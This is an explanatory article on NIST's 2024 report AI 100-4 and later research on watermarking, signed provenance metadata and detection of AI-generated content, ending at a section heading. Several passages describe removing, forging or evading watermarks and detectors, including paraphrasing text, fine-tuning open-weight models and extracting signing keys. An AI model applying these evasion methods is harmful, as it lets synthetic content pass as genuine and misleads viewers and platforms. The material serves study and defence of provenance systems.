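# NIST AI 100-4: what the US government's 2024 report found on watermarking, provenance and detection of AI content, and on open models

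## What NIST was asked to write, and what kind of report it produced

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) concludes that no watermark, provenance record or detector deals with AI-generated content comprehensively on its own, and that the value of each depends on who uses it and for what. It adds that researchers have yet to fully examine how well many of the techniques work, and that most may be years away from wide use on mobile devices.

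The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards, published NIST AI 100-4 on 20 November 2024. The report defines synthetic content as images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have significantly altered or generated. Much of this content is harmless, but generative AI makes some old harms easier to commit, such as fraud with a cloned voice and sexual images of real people made without their consent. NIST set out to describe the two broad ways engineers have responded, which are recording where content came from and looking for signs that a machine made it.

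The assignment came from Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI that President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Section 4.5 of the order

Section 4.5, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), has two aims. One is to build up the ability to identify and label what AI systems produce. The other is to establish the authenticity of the federal government's own digital content, synthetic or not. The work was to start with a report under subsection 4.5(a). The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to send it to the president's national security adviser and to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It had to identify existing standards, tools, methods and practices, and possible new "science-backed" ones, for six purposes:

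1. authenticating content and tracking its provenance, meaning its origin and the changes people have made to it;
2. labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks;
3. detecting synthetic content;
4. preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent;
5. testing the software that does any of this;
6. auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

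The next steps would have put the survey into practice. Under 4.5(b), Commerce had 180 days from submitting the report to develop guidance with OMB on tools for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content. Under 4.5(c), OMB had another 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish, such as press photos and videos. Under 4.5(d), the council that writes the government's procurement rules had to consider amending them to reflect the guidance, which might have changed contract terms for suppliers. None of the four subsections required a private AI company to mark or detect anything.

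It is not obvious which of these steps AI 100-4 was meant to fulfil. The order provides for a report in 4.5(a) and for guidance in 4.5(b), and NIST's web page on its work under the order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses both words, calling AI 100-4 its "first synthetic content guidance report". The US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST, announced it in the same terms, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*. The timing also fits 4.5(b), since the guidance was due in late December 2024, about a month after AI 100-4 was published. The subject matter fits either step, because the guidance had to cover the same six purposes as the report.

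Other documents, though, suggest that NIST wrote the report under 4.5(a). NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, under a heading that cites that subsection, says NIST would write a draft for public comment, which would inform the Secretary's report to the White House. There were therefore two documents, and the Secretary's came first. Axios' *White House hits latest AI EO deadlines* (2024) reports that Commerce submitted it in time for the June deadline, and the White House's October fact sheet, *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), lists a "final report" on the subject among the completed tasks. NIST's list of its duties under the order includes the report but not the guidance. In Inside Government Contracts' *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024), the law firm Covington also reads the November publication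 as fulfilling 4.5(a).

AI 100-4 is most likely the public product of the 4.5(a) work, with "guidance report" used as a loose label. Commerce may have intended the same text to serve as its guidance under 4.5(b), but none of these documents assigns it to that section. OMB's 180-day period for labelling government content began with the guidance, so if AI 100-4 was not that guidance, publishing it did not start the period.

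### From draft to final version

NIST (2023) asked the public for information in December 2023 and released a draft on 29 April 2024. NIST (2024) set a 2 June deadline for comments, which left Commerce a little over three weeks before its report was due. The agency's editorial board approved the final text on 18 November. NIST released it on 20 November, the first day of the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, where synthetic content was one of the themes (NIST, *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*). The title page names only the Commerce Secretary and the NIST director, but the agency's citation record credits Chandra, Dunietz and four colleagues (2024).

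NIST lists nearly fifty submissions on the draft. Some came from civil society groups, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Others came from organisations with a direct stake in the techniques under review, including Adobe and the coalition behind the main standard for provenance metadata.

The main conclusion, that none of the techniques is comprehensive on its own, appears in both NIST's draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) and the final version. Other things changed, and comments may explain some of them. NIST had asked commenters whether the draft dealt sufficiently with "socio-technical" concerns, meaning how people and institutions use the tools. The final version has a section on labels and how viewers perceive them, with subsections on public trust and on communicating uncertainty. The draft's table of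 contents lists no such section.

The final summary is also more cautious than the draft's. It adds the warning about unexamined efficacy and distant deployment. NIST also cut the claim that these techniques help people assert ownership of content, and removed copyright from its list of harms. It is unclear whether any commenter prompted those cuts.

### A review, with no measurements of its own

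NIST ran no tests for AI 100-4. Chandra and colleagues gathered published papers, technical specifications and public comments, explained how each technique works, and passed on the results that other people had reported. The evidence is therefore of very different kinds: mathematical proofs, laboratory attacks on watermarks, user studies, and an exercise in which the makers of a standard assessed its possible harms themselves. The figures are also hard to compare. One team's detection rate depends on its own images, its own attacks and its own threshold for calling something synthetic, and another team's rate depends on different ones. NIST does not rank the techniques, and a disclaimer makes clear that naming a product is no endorsement of it. (The agency did have a measuring project at the time, a challenge to develop methods for detecting AI-generated content, but that was separate work.)

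The report also doesn't bind anyone. It describes techniques as "building blocks" and ends most of its main parts with lists of open research problems. Milner, Brennan and colleagues, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, pointed out in *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance* that NIST guidance is generally voluntary but can set expectations across an industry and end up in contracts.

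The report excludes methods for watermarking a model, which check whether one model is a copy, perhaps slightly altered, of another. These could help a company that suspects theft of its model, but they don't show where a picture came from, even though some of the underlying mathematics is the same. NIST also leaves out an approach that needs no watermark, in which a generation service stores everything it produces and checks whether a suspicious item closely matches something in the store. Too few people had studied how well this would work, whether it would scale, or how it would affect users' privacy. Education, regulation and market incentives are mostly out of scope, although NIST thinks the technical methods may need them to succeed.

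The report also has a long section on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It covers filters on training data, prompts and outputs; shared databases of digital fingerprints for known images; and tests of what a model can be made to produce.

### One image, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks an online image generator for a picture of a flooded subway station and posts it during a storm. NIST divides the life of such a picture into creation, publication and consumption. Most of the measures it discusses apply to creation and consumption.

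When the service creates content, it can add a watermark, which is a signal in the content itself. People can perceive an overt watermark, such as a semi-transparent logo, while a covert one is machine-readable and hard for people to notice. The simplest covert watermarks store a message in the last binary digits of chosen pixels. A pixel's brightness is usually a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, so changing the last digit shifts the brightness by only one step, which nobody will see. However, ordinary compression can erase the message. Sturdier schemes spread the signal through the whole picture. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image. The "tree ring" watermark hides a pattern in that starting noise, and someone who has the model can later work backwards from the image to look for it.

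A watermark is public if everyone has what they need to detect it, and private if only a privileged group can, such as the company that runs the generator. The choice affects how easily other people can check an image and how much an attacker can learn. An attacker may want to remove a watermark from marked content, so that a fake image of a flood passes as a photograph, or to forge one in other content, so that a genuine photograph of a flood is taken for a fake.

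The service can also attach metadata, which is information about the file, such as which tool made the picture, when, and what edits followed. Metadata can travel with the file or sit in an external database. Plain metadata is weak evidence because anyone who copies the file can rewrite its metadata. Signed metadata is stronger because the service uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the picture and its metadata. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the service vouched for this combination and that nobody has changed either part since. The signature shows who vouched for the metadata, but not whether the metadata is true. The most prominent specification for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, and is also called C2PA.

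NIST groups watermarks and metadata as provenance data tracking, which means recording where content came from and how it changed. Cameras can also record this information for real photographs, so a provenance record doesn't necessarily mean the content is AI-generated.

Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files, sometimes to protect users' privacy. A good covert watermark should survive the upload, along with some cropping and compression, but it usually carries far less information than metadata. NIST suggests that a service could use both, because the watermark is likely to last and the signed metadata provides more detail to anyone who still receives it.

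When the picture reaches a viewer, the platform can look for a watermark or metadata and show a label if it finds one. If it finds neither, it can still use content-based detection, which classifies content as synthetic from unintended traces of generation, such as reflections that don't match the lighting or an unusual balance of coarse and fine detail. This needs no cooperation from whoever made the picture, but it never gives certainty. Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a picture counts as synthetic.

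That choice involves the true positive rate, which is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 1%, a platform that checks a million genuine photographs will wrongly flag 10,000 of them. At 0.01% it will flag 100, but the stricter threshold will usually let more synthetic pictures through. Some researchers therefore set a very low false positive rate and report how many synthetic items the detector still catches. The same two measures apply to watermark detectors, where "positive" means that the mark is present.

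When a company runs a model on its own server, it controls the software that adds the mark. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numerical parameters it acquires in training. Whoever runs the model also controls any marking software that comes with it, so the company may no longer control how its output is marked. A weight-embedded watermark would not need such software, because the model's own weights would produce the mark. NIST's glossary has no entry for open-weight models. The order covers models with "widely available" weights in a separate section, 4.6, and assigns the report on them to a different part of the Commerce Department.

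## Proofs, laboratory tests and user studies: the report's findings on each technique

Most of the marks NIST reviews come from software that runs alongside the model. The red/green watermark for text is the easiest to follow in detail because it is a statistical pattern, and a short calculation gives the odds that it would arise by chance.

### The red/green watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In the red/green scheme, the software computes a hash of the preceding text, which is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It uses the hash to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens before picking one. It makes new lists for each token.

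Readers won't notice the watermark, because a green word usually fits about as well as a red one. But anyone who can recompute the hashes can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model.

Suppose a text has T tokens, the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and g of the tokens turn out to be green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green with probability γ each time, so the expected count is γT. The test measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

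$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Take 200 words, counting each as one token, with half the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5) and 130 green words. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. So z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by luck. (The calculation treats the words as independent, so a text that keeps repeating one green phrase can score too high.)

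Many weaknesses of text watermarks follow from this formula. The score grows with the square root of the text's length. With the same 65% share of green words, a 50-word text scores 2.1, while a 400-word text scores 6. Rewriting the text pulls the green share back towards 50%. If it fell to 57.5%, the 200-word text would score 2.1, and it would take 800 words to get back to 4.2. Some text also can't be watermarked. NIST's example is "1 + 1 =", which has only one plausible continuation, whether or not it is on the green list.

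### What the impossibility proofs assume

Researchers have proved, and experiments have confirmed, that an attacker can reliably remove any image watermark that keeps the marked picture close, pixel by pixel, to an unmarked original. The proof doesn't apply to tree-ring watermarks, which shape the picture from the first random noise onwards and so have no unmarked original to stay close to. Experimenters have still removed tree-ring marks when they had enough access to the detector or a large collection of marked images.

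Several proofs show that an attacker can in principle defeat any text watermark. They rest on different assumptions about the attacker's computing power, whether the attacker can alter the text without spoiling it, how tightly a user can constrain the model's output, and what counts as successful removal. NIST infers that the proofs may not hold in some practical circumstances, and that text watermarking could be secure there. The inference seems logically sound, but it establishes only a possibility. Someone would still have to show which real attackers don't meet the assumptions, which NIST lists as an open research problem.

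Another mathematical result favors detection. Even if rewriting has nearly removed the watermark, a detector's ability to classify a source correctly improves exponentially with the number of independent samples. Similarly, 100 tosses are too few to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one, but after 100,000 tosses, the expected surplus of 1,000 heads over a fair coin's average is more than six standard deviations. The result could help a platform that suspects one account of posting thousands of machine-written reviews, but it does little for a teacher with a single essay.

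Proofs can also favour the defender more directly. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a stated size will make a particular classifier misclassify an image. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, which an attacker is free to make.

### Watermarks under attack in the laboratory

Experiments on text match the formula's prediction about length. For texts of about 225 words, repeated paraphrasing can cut the detection rate to 20%. In more practical settings, researchers found that paraphrasing made short texts substantially harder to detect, but had only a slight effect on texts longer than about 400 words. These figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that detection is reliable above 400 words.

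Watermarks can also be forged. Forgery reduced the performance of image watermark detectors by around 5–20%, depending on the watermark. For some text watermarks, researchers used their own unwatermarked model to produce text that detectors attributed to another model 80% of the time. NIST thinks this may not be a major security risk if the watermark is only used to tell whether a machine wrote the text, since a machine did. But it matters a great deal if the watermark is used to identify whose model wrote it.

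Making a watermark more robust also makes it easier to forge. A robust text watermark survives small edits, so someone can insert an insult or reverse a claim and the altered text will still be marked as the model's output. Audio and video watermarks have been studied less. Early work found that audio watermarks withstand the kinds of distortion they were trained on but are much less robust to others.

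A successful laboratory attack proves that removal or forgery is possible, but not how many people will attempt it. NIST calls for research on how often real users try and how often they succeed. Withstanding one set of attacks doesn't prove that a defence is secure. Some defences that did so later failed against other attacks, and mainstream tests often leave out known attacks.

This also applies to newer and better results. SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, and in October 2025 the company's researchers published figures for SynthID-O, a variant of the image mark for outside partners. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SynthID-O achieved a true positive rate of 99.72% across worst-case transformations, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, against 83.37% for the next best method. The "worst case" covers only the transformations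 that Google chose to test. If the result holds up outside Google, it is a large improvement on the marks that NIST reviewed.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2026 a SynthID mark exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had screenshotted it and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. One success is weak evidence of how often watermarks fail, because news outlets won't report a fake that has lost its mark as a watermarking failure.

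### Detectors that work without a mark

Results for content-based detection vary too widely for an average to be meaningful. Accuracy here is the share of items classified correctly at a chosen cutoff. AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random synthetic item higher than a random human-made one. Random guessing would score 50% on either measure on a balanced test.

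| Content | Figures in NIST's review | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 61–70% accuracy (2023); 50–62% accuracy, AUC 52–91% (2022) | Generators that the detector had not trained on |
| Video | 62–99% accuracy, AUC 82–98% | A 2023 survey of many detectors and datasets |
| Audio | 50% to well above 90% accuracy | Results as of September 2024 |
| Short texts | Little better than chance | Several studies |
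| Texts of about 750 words | AUC about 90%; about 80% or above after paraphrasing | The post-paraphrasing figure is for the best detectors |

The image rows are probably the most realistic, because someone checking a suspicious picture seldom knows what made it. AUC reaches 91% while accuracy stays at or below 62%, so at least some detectors ranked images fairly well but used the wrong cutoff, perhaps because a cutoff that suits familiar generators doesn't always suit new ones.

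The table doesn't show how well current detectors handle current images, because a detector's score depends on the generators used in the test, and these date from 2024 or earlier. The drop in scores on unfamiliar generators is the more useful finding, since new generators keep appearing.

Even then, people couldn't reliably identify AI content. In one 2023 experiment, experienced chatbot users classified answers correctly 61–100% of the time, depending on language and subject. People in another text study that year did no better than chance, and neither did people judging images, audio and video in 2024. By September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, in *Drowning in AI Slop*, considered human annotators increasingly unable to tell advanced AI generation from other advanced manipulation.

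Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags if few of the items it checks are synthetic. NIST asks whether a true positive rate of 80% at a false positive rate of 1% would be sufficient, and answers that it depends on the use. These rates are an illustration, not any detector's measured score. Suppose a university uses such a detector to check 10,000 texts, of which 1% are synthetic. The detector catches 80 of the 100 synthetic texts, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 human ones, which is 99. If the university accused all 179 students whose texts were flagged, 99 of them would be innocent. If half the texts were synthetic, the same detector would produce 4,000 correct flags and 50 wrong ones.

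An overall false positive rate can also hide differences between groups. Text detectors have more often mistaken human-written English for AI output when the writer wasn't a native speaker, and most were built for English. NIST notes that students have already been falsely accused of cheating because of such tools. A laboratory benchmark can measure false positive and false negative rates, for each group if designed to, but it can't determine what share of a particular set of texts is synthetic or how many false accusations are acceptable.

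### What a signature proves, and how C2PA was assessed

Signed metadata avoids these probabilities, because a signature either matches the file or doesn't. But a match shows only who vouched for the file. To conclude that a photograph shows a real flood, a viewer also has to trust several people and organisations.

Signed metadata is reliable only if three conditions hold. First, a certificate authority, which vouches for the owners of keys, must have checked the signer's identity properly. Standards vary between authorities, and attackers occasionally compromise one. Second, the key must not have been stolen. This is a particular worry with cameras, because a camera that works offline has to store its key inside it. Third, the signer must have known that the metadata was correct. NIST gives the example of a camera that signs an image its own AI has already altered. Even when all three conditions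 hold, the scene might be staged or the caption false, a limit that *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, also stresses.

In 2024 there was very little evidence on whether C2PA works. Its evaluation had consisted mainly of harms modelling by C2PA itself, which means considering who might suffer from a system or its misuse and how to reduce the damage. C2PA identified loss of privacy, money and dignity, and overreliance on the system, as possible harms. This is useful for design, since a photographer in a dangerous place might well need to know that a file could reveal their location. But NIST points out that harms modelling does not try to measure benefits, and asks for quantitative tests of effectiveness and further threat evaluation. Outside experts had already raised concerns about C2PA's security and complexity.

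### What labels do to trust

User studies come closer to measuring benefit, because they look at what people believe after seeing provenance information. In one experiment that NIST reviews, this information lowered trust in manipulated media, as intended. However, when the provenance was marked as falsified or incomplete, participants trusted the content less than if they had seen no provenance, even when the media was honest. They seem to have mistaken a problem with the provenance record for a problem with the media itself. NIST concludes that if the effect is widespread, showing people flawed provenance could be worse than showing them none.

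Other research in the review found that a misinformation label made less impression on people than the story in the content, which suggests that labels may matter less than their designers assume. Wording is also a problem because many viewers take "AI-generated", which describes how content was made, to mean "deceptive", which describes its effect.

Later studies have had mixed results. In their survey of the research, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several in which labels helped people recognise AI content, and found that users generally want labels. They also cite evidence that labels can reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI content, and can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. The second effect is more worrying for any system that labels only some AI content, because the fakes it misses become a bit more convincing. Engagement can also fall when a post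 carries an AI label, which gives creators a commercial reason not to disclose their use of AI.

Experiments like these can show that a label changes what participants believe under test conditions, but not how it affects someone who scrolls past it in half a second. Audits of real platforms also suggest that the label will often be missing.

### SynthID and C2PA in use by 2026

NIST worried that each developer would have its own watermark and detector, so anyone with a suspicious file would have to try one service after another. If detection is private, whoever holds the detector must be trustworthy and may become a bottleneck. Making the detector public removes the bottleneck but lets attackers test their forgeries against it.

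Google has since solved part of this. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone platform for checking whether content came from Google's AI or from industry partners' tools. The partners are OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon", according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). Before that, Google's Gemini chatbot could read only the marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's site could read only those from OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023.

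Google still controls the detector, though. Users must sign in, daily limits apply, and the terms ban bulk checking by software. These restrictions make it harder to test forgeries by trial and error, which was NIST's concern about public detection, but they also limit independent research. A negative result means only that the detector found no confident signal. The file might come from a company outside the scheme, or heavy editing might have removed the watermark. A positive result doesn't show whether AI made the picture or only retouched it.

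Many companies are still outside. Meta has its own checker, but Constantin reports that in July 2026 Reuters found that it missed cropped versions of fakes made with Meta's own tools. In August, after new laws in California and the EU took effect, Indicator, an outlet that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator. Recognising its own images should be a company's easiest detection task, since it controls both the mark and the tool that reads it.

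C2PA metadata, known to consumers as Content Credentials, has also spread. As OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains, the company attaches it to images together with SynthID, the pairing that NIST suggested. But metadata is still easily lost through screenshots, re-encoding and uploads, so viewers can't infer anything from its absence, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

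Audits have measured how platforms use these signals. In October 2025 Indicator posted AI content 516 times across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts. In a second audit in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Part of the cause is that Meta's generator records AI origin in an older metadata field. The press standards body IPTC infers from the results that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't check that field.

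The most thorough audit is by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the files that arrived with standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. The team also had experts identify deepfakes among existing posts on politically or socially risky subjects. The platforms had labelled only 33% of these deepfakes, which had reached a median of 160,000 views. Many of them may never have carried a signal, in which case better signal detection would not have caught them.

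## When the model's weights are public: the report's reasoning and later experiments

Those audits measured what happens to marks that companies put on their own output. A company that publishes its model's weights can't rely on such marks, because other people run the model on their own computers. NIST's report has no chapter on open-weight models. NIST discusses them in a paragraph on watermark security, a list of research problems, a few sentences on text detection and the chapter on sexual abuse imagery.

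### NIST's argument and the evidence behind it

Most watermarking software is separate from the model, so anyone who has the code that runs the model can change it to stop adding the mark, usually without retraining. Someone who runs the same weights in other software may get unmarked text without trying to.

NIST cites no experiment showing that people who run a model on their own computers can switch off its marking. It doesn't really need one, because those people control the computer. An experiment could show how many users leave the marking on, but not that users are unable to switch it off.

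Other claims do need evidence, and NIST gives rather little:

- Where developers have trained the model itself to add a watermark, NIST thinks "limited additional training" may remove that behaviour. It cites no experiment.
- Someone with a language model's weights can tune it to produce text that content-based detectors miss. NIST cites one study, in which a range of detectors did no better than chance on the tuned model's text, and sometimes worse.
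- People who make abusive sexual images often use freely available models, or build small ones from open code, and can easily remove the safeguards. NIST links to a press article, which can show that this happens but not how often.

The chapter on abuse imagery also contains NIST's strongest statement about open models. NIST expects that people will be able to remove any provenance barrier relatively easily unless engineers can make models "irreversibly output pre-watermarked images". A watermark that survived most of what users ordinarily do to a model would fail this very demanding standard but could still be useful. NIST reasons similarly about filters that block abusive prompts. Open-source image packages include these filters less often than hosted services do, and users can bypass them more easily.

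NIST's April 2024 draft made some claims more strongly than the final version and was more hopeful about watermarks and signed metadata. The draft said that people with the source code could "easily" disable watermarking. The final version drops "easily", but this makes little difference to the argument because both versions say that disabling it doesn't typically require retraining the model. The draft also said that "most" malicious makers of abuse imagery used open-source tools, which the final version changes to "often". The draft suggested that robust watermarks and signed metadata "could add barriers" for these people, whereas the final version has the much more pessimistic sentence about irreversible marking. NIST had asked for comments on how protections against abuse imagery work in "open versus closed models", but it is unclear whether the replies led to any of these edits.

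The final version also adds the research goal of changing a model's weights so that its output carries a watermark without extra software. A footnote mentions an existing approach that alters the training data, but NIST notes that people mainly use it to protect intellectual property and that it has significant limitations.

### Why a signing key could not stay secret

Signed metadata has a similar problem with open models. This is an inference from how digital signatures work, not a finding by NIST.

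An online image service can keep its private signing key on the company's server. An open-weight model runs on the user's computer, so the key has to come with the download if the model is to sign pictures in the developer's name without contacting the developer. Someone with full control of the computer can then extract the key, because the signing software must be able to use it. Anyone with a copy could sign any file as that model's output, including a genuine photograph. The developer could revoke the key, but that would also cast doubt on every legitimate signature made with it.

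Keys stored in offline cameras, which concern NIST, pose a milder version of this problem. A camera maker can build secure hardware into each device, but the developer of an open model doesn't choose the computer it runs on.

The developer could instead keep the key on a server and sign the pictures users send in. Signing would then be as optional as the marking software, and the developer might be unable to tell reliably whether its model had made them. Users could also sign with their own keys, which would show who vouched for a picture but not prove which model made it.

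### How weights can carry a watermark

Researchers were already working on watermarks embedded in model weights when NIST listed them as a research goal. NIST's draft gave Stable Signature as an example of fine-tuning an image generator so that its outputs contain a recognisable pattern. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues compared several text watermark designs on the same model.

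One design, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024, uses distillation, meaning that one model learns to imitate another. The "teacher" is an ordinary model with red/green software attached. The "student" trains to match the teacher's probabilities after the software has raised those of the green tokens. For a text with tokens numbered by *t*, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\tilde{p}_t \,\|\, p_t\right)$$

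Here p̃ is the teacher's marked probabilities for the next token and p is the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. After training, the student favours green tokens without extra software, and the mark can still be detected with the usual count of green tokens.

Christ and colleagues, also in 2024, proposed a simpler change. The developer draws one secret random number for every token in the vocabulary and permanently adds it to the model's score for that token. The detector looks up the numbers for the tokens in a text. They roughly cancel out in ordinary text, but in marked text the positive numbers outweigh the negative ones because they made their tokens more likely to be chosen. Christ and colleagues proved that the mark is robust under certain assumptions about the attacker, but Gloaguen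 and colleagues consider those assumptions unrealistic. The mark also needs a component that prominent open models don't have, so Gloaguen and colleagues don't count it as durable on current designs, however well it scores.

GaussMark, which Block and colleagues published in 2025, makes small random changes to the model's existing weights. Its detector checks whether moving the weights slightly further in the same direction would make the text more probable. This takes more computation than counting green tokens because the detector has to run the model.

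### Detection after compression, merging and fine-tuning

People who download a model often change it for reasons unrelated to watermarks. They may store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or set some weights to zero (pruning) to save memory. They may also combine its weights with another model's (merging) or train it further on their own data (fine-tuning).

Gloaguen and colleagues made these changes to watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. Each version then wrote 100 continuations of news-like text, each 200 tokens long. The table shows the share of continuations that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 5%.

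| Change to the model | Distilled red/green mark | Fixed number per token | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 100% | Not tested | 97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Light fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 75% | 67% | 69% |
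| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

(Light fine-tuning here is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights alone. The compression rows show one of several methods that the team tried, with similar results for the others.)

Compression barely affects the watermarks, probably because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which now includes favouring certain tokens. Fine-tuning on web text removes them, because that text has no watermark and a model that learns to predict it also learns to stop favouring those tokens.

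Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so a figure near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Small differences between the columns could be chance, but the fall from 99% to 35% is far too large for that. At this threshold the detector would flag 5% of unmarked texts, so a detection rate of 22% means that only a faint watermark signal remains.

The mathematics row makes the marks look more durable than they are. Gloaguen and colleagues tuned the model on mathematics but measured the mark on news-like text, and it was significantly weaker when they measured it on mathematics. *OpenStamp* (2026), which introduces a newer watermark, describes a similar pattern in which a mark can stay strong in general text after instruction tuning but weaken when the model follows instructions. This makes detection harder because people usually tune a model on the kind of task they want it to do.

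### Attempts to make the mark last

One remedy is to train the watermark in for longer. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on a model based on GPT-2, a much smaller and older design, increasing the training from 40 million tokens to about nine billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 84% of texts, up from 73% with the shorter training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it caught 91%, up from 66%. Training at this scale is expensive for a large model, and the team couldn't tell whether the result would hold for one.

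Another approach is to prepare the mark for a particular kind of change. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, did this for merging, which is common enough that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on the website Hugging Face. At each training step, their method makes a temporary mixture of the marked model and the unmarked original:

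$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$$

Here θ stands for the marked model's weights, θ₀ for the original's, and α for the marked model's share, which the method picks at random between 10% and 100%. The method then adjusts the marked weights so that the merged model also produces watermarked text.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with one common merging method, the practice raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by up to 51 points, at a false positive rate of 1%. The team also merged two versions of the same marked model, one tuned on German and the other on mathematics. The merged model carried a stronger mark than either version, perhaps because the two rounds of tuning had damaged the mark in different ways and averaging diluted the damage.

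Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects.

*OpenStamp* alters the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. The new weights contain a fixed set of green lists, and the model's state at each step determines how much each list counts. To check a text, the detector needs both the marked model and the unmarked original, which the developer keeps private. It adds up

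$$\Lambda = \sum_t \log\frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

where q is the probability that the marked model gives to the token actually in the text, and p is the original model's probability for the same token. Suppose the marked model gives a word a 20% chance and the original gives it 10%. The word adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A word that the marked model considers half as likely subtracts the same amount.

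If the detector flags only texts that score at least 4.6, it will wrongly flag at most 1% of texts from the unmarked original model, because e^−4.6 is about 0.01. Seven words like the one in the example would reach that score if the scores of the other words summed to zero. The 1% limit applies only to text from the original model, so human writing would need a separate test.

In the *OpenStamp* tests, every watermark weakened as fine-tuning on web text continued, but OpenStamp's own watermark stayed more detectable than GaussMark, the distilled red/green mark and the method of Christ and colleagues. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) later tested it independently on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. After 8-bit compression or pruning 30% of the weights, the detector still detected 85.6% to 94.8% of marked texts. After 500 steps of light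 fine-tuning on web text, it detected 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on the other.

These texts were only 64 tokens long, which makes detection harder, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 200-token texts. The detector wrongly flagged none of the 500 texts from each unmarked model, although a true error rate of up to about 0.6% would be consistent with that result. Shekhar and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the probability of missing a marked text, but all eight limits they calculated in their tests were 1.0, so they didn't guarantee that the detector would catch any marked text.

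None of these marks is close to "irreversible", and NIST's untested remark about limited additional training now has good support, at least for text. Most of this fine-tuning was the kind that ordinary users do, and someone determined to remove a mark could do more. But all these experiments used language models with at most eight billion parameters, whereas NIST's sentence about irreversible marking concerned images. They don't show how long a mark would last in an image generator or in the largest open models.

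### The uses of a fragile mark

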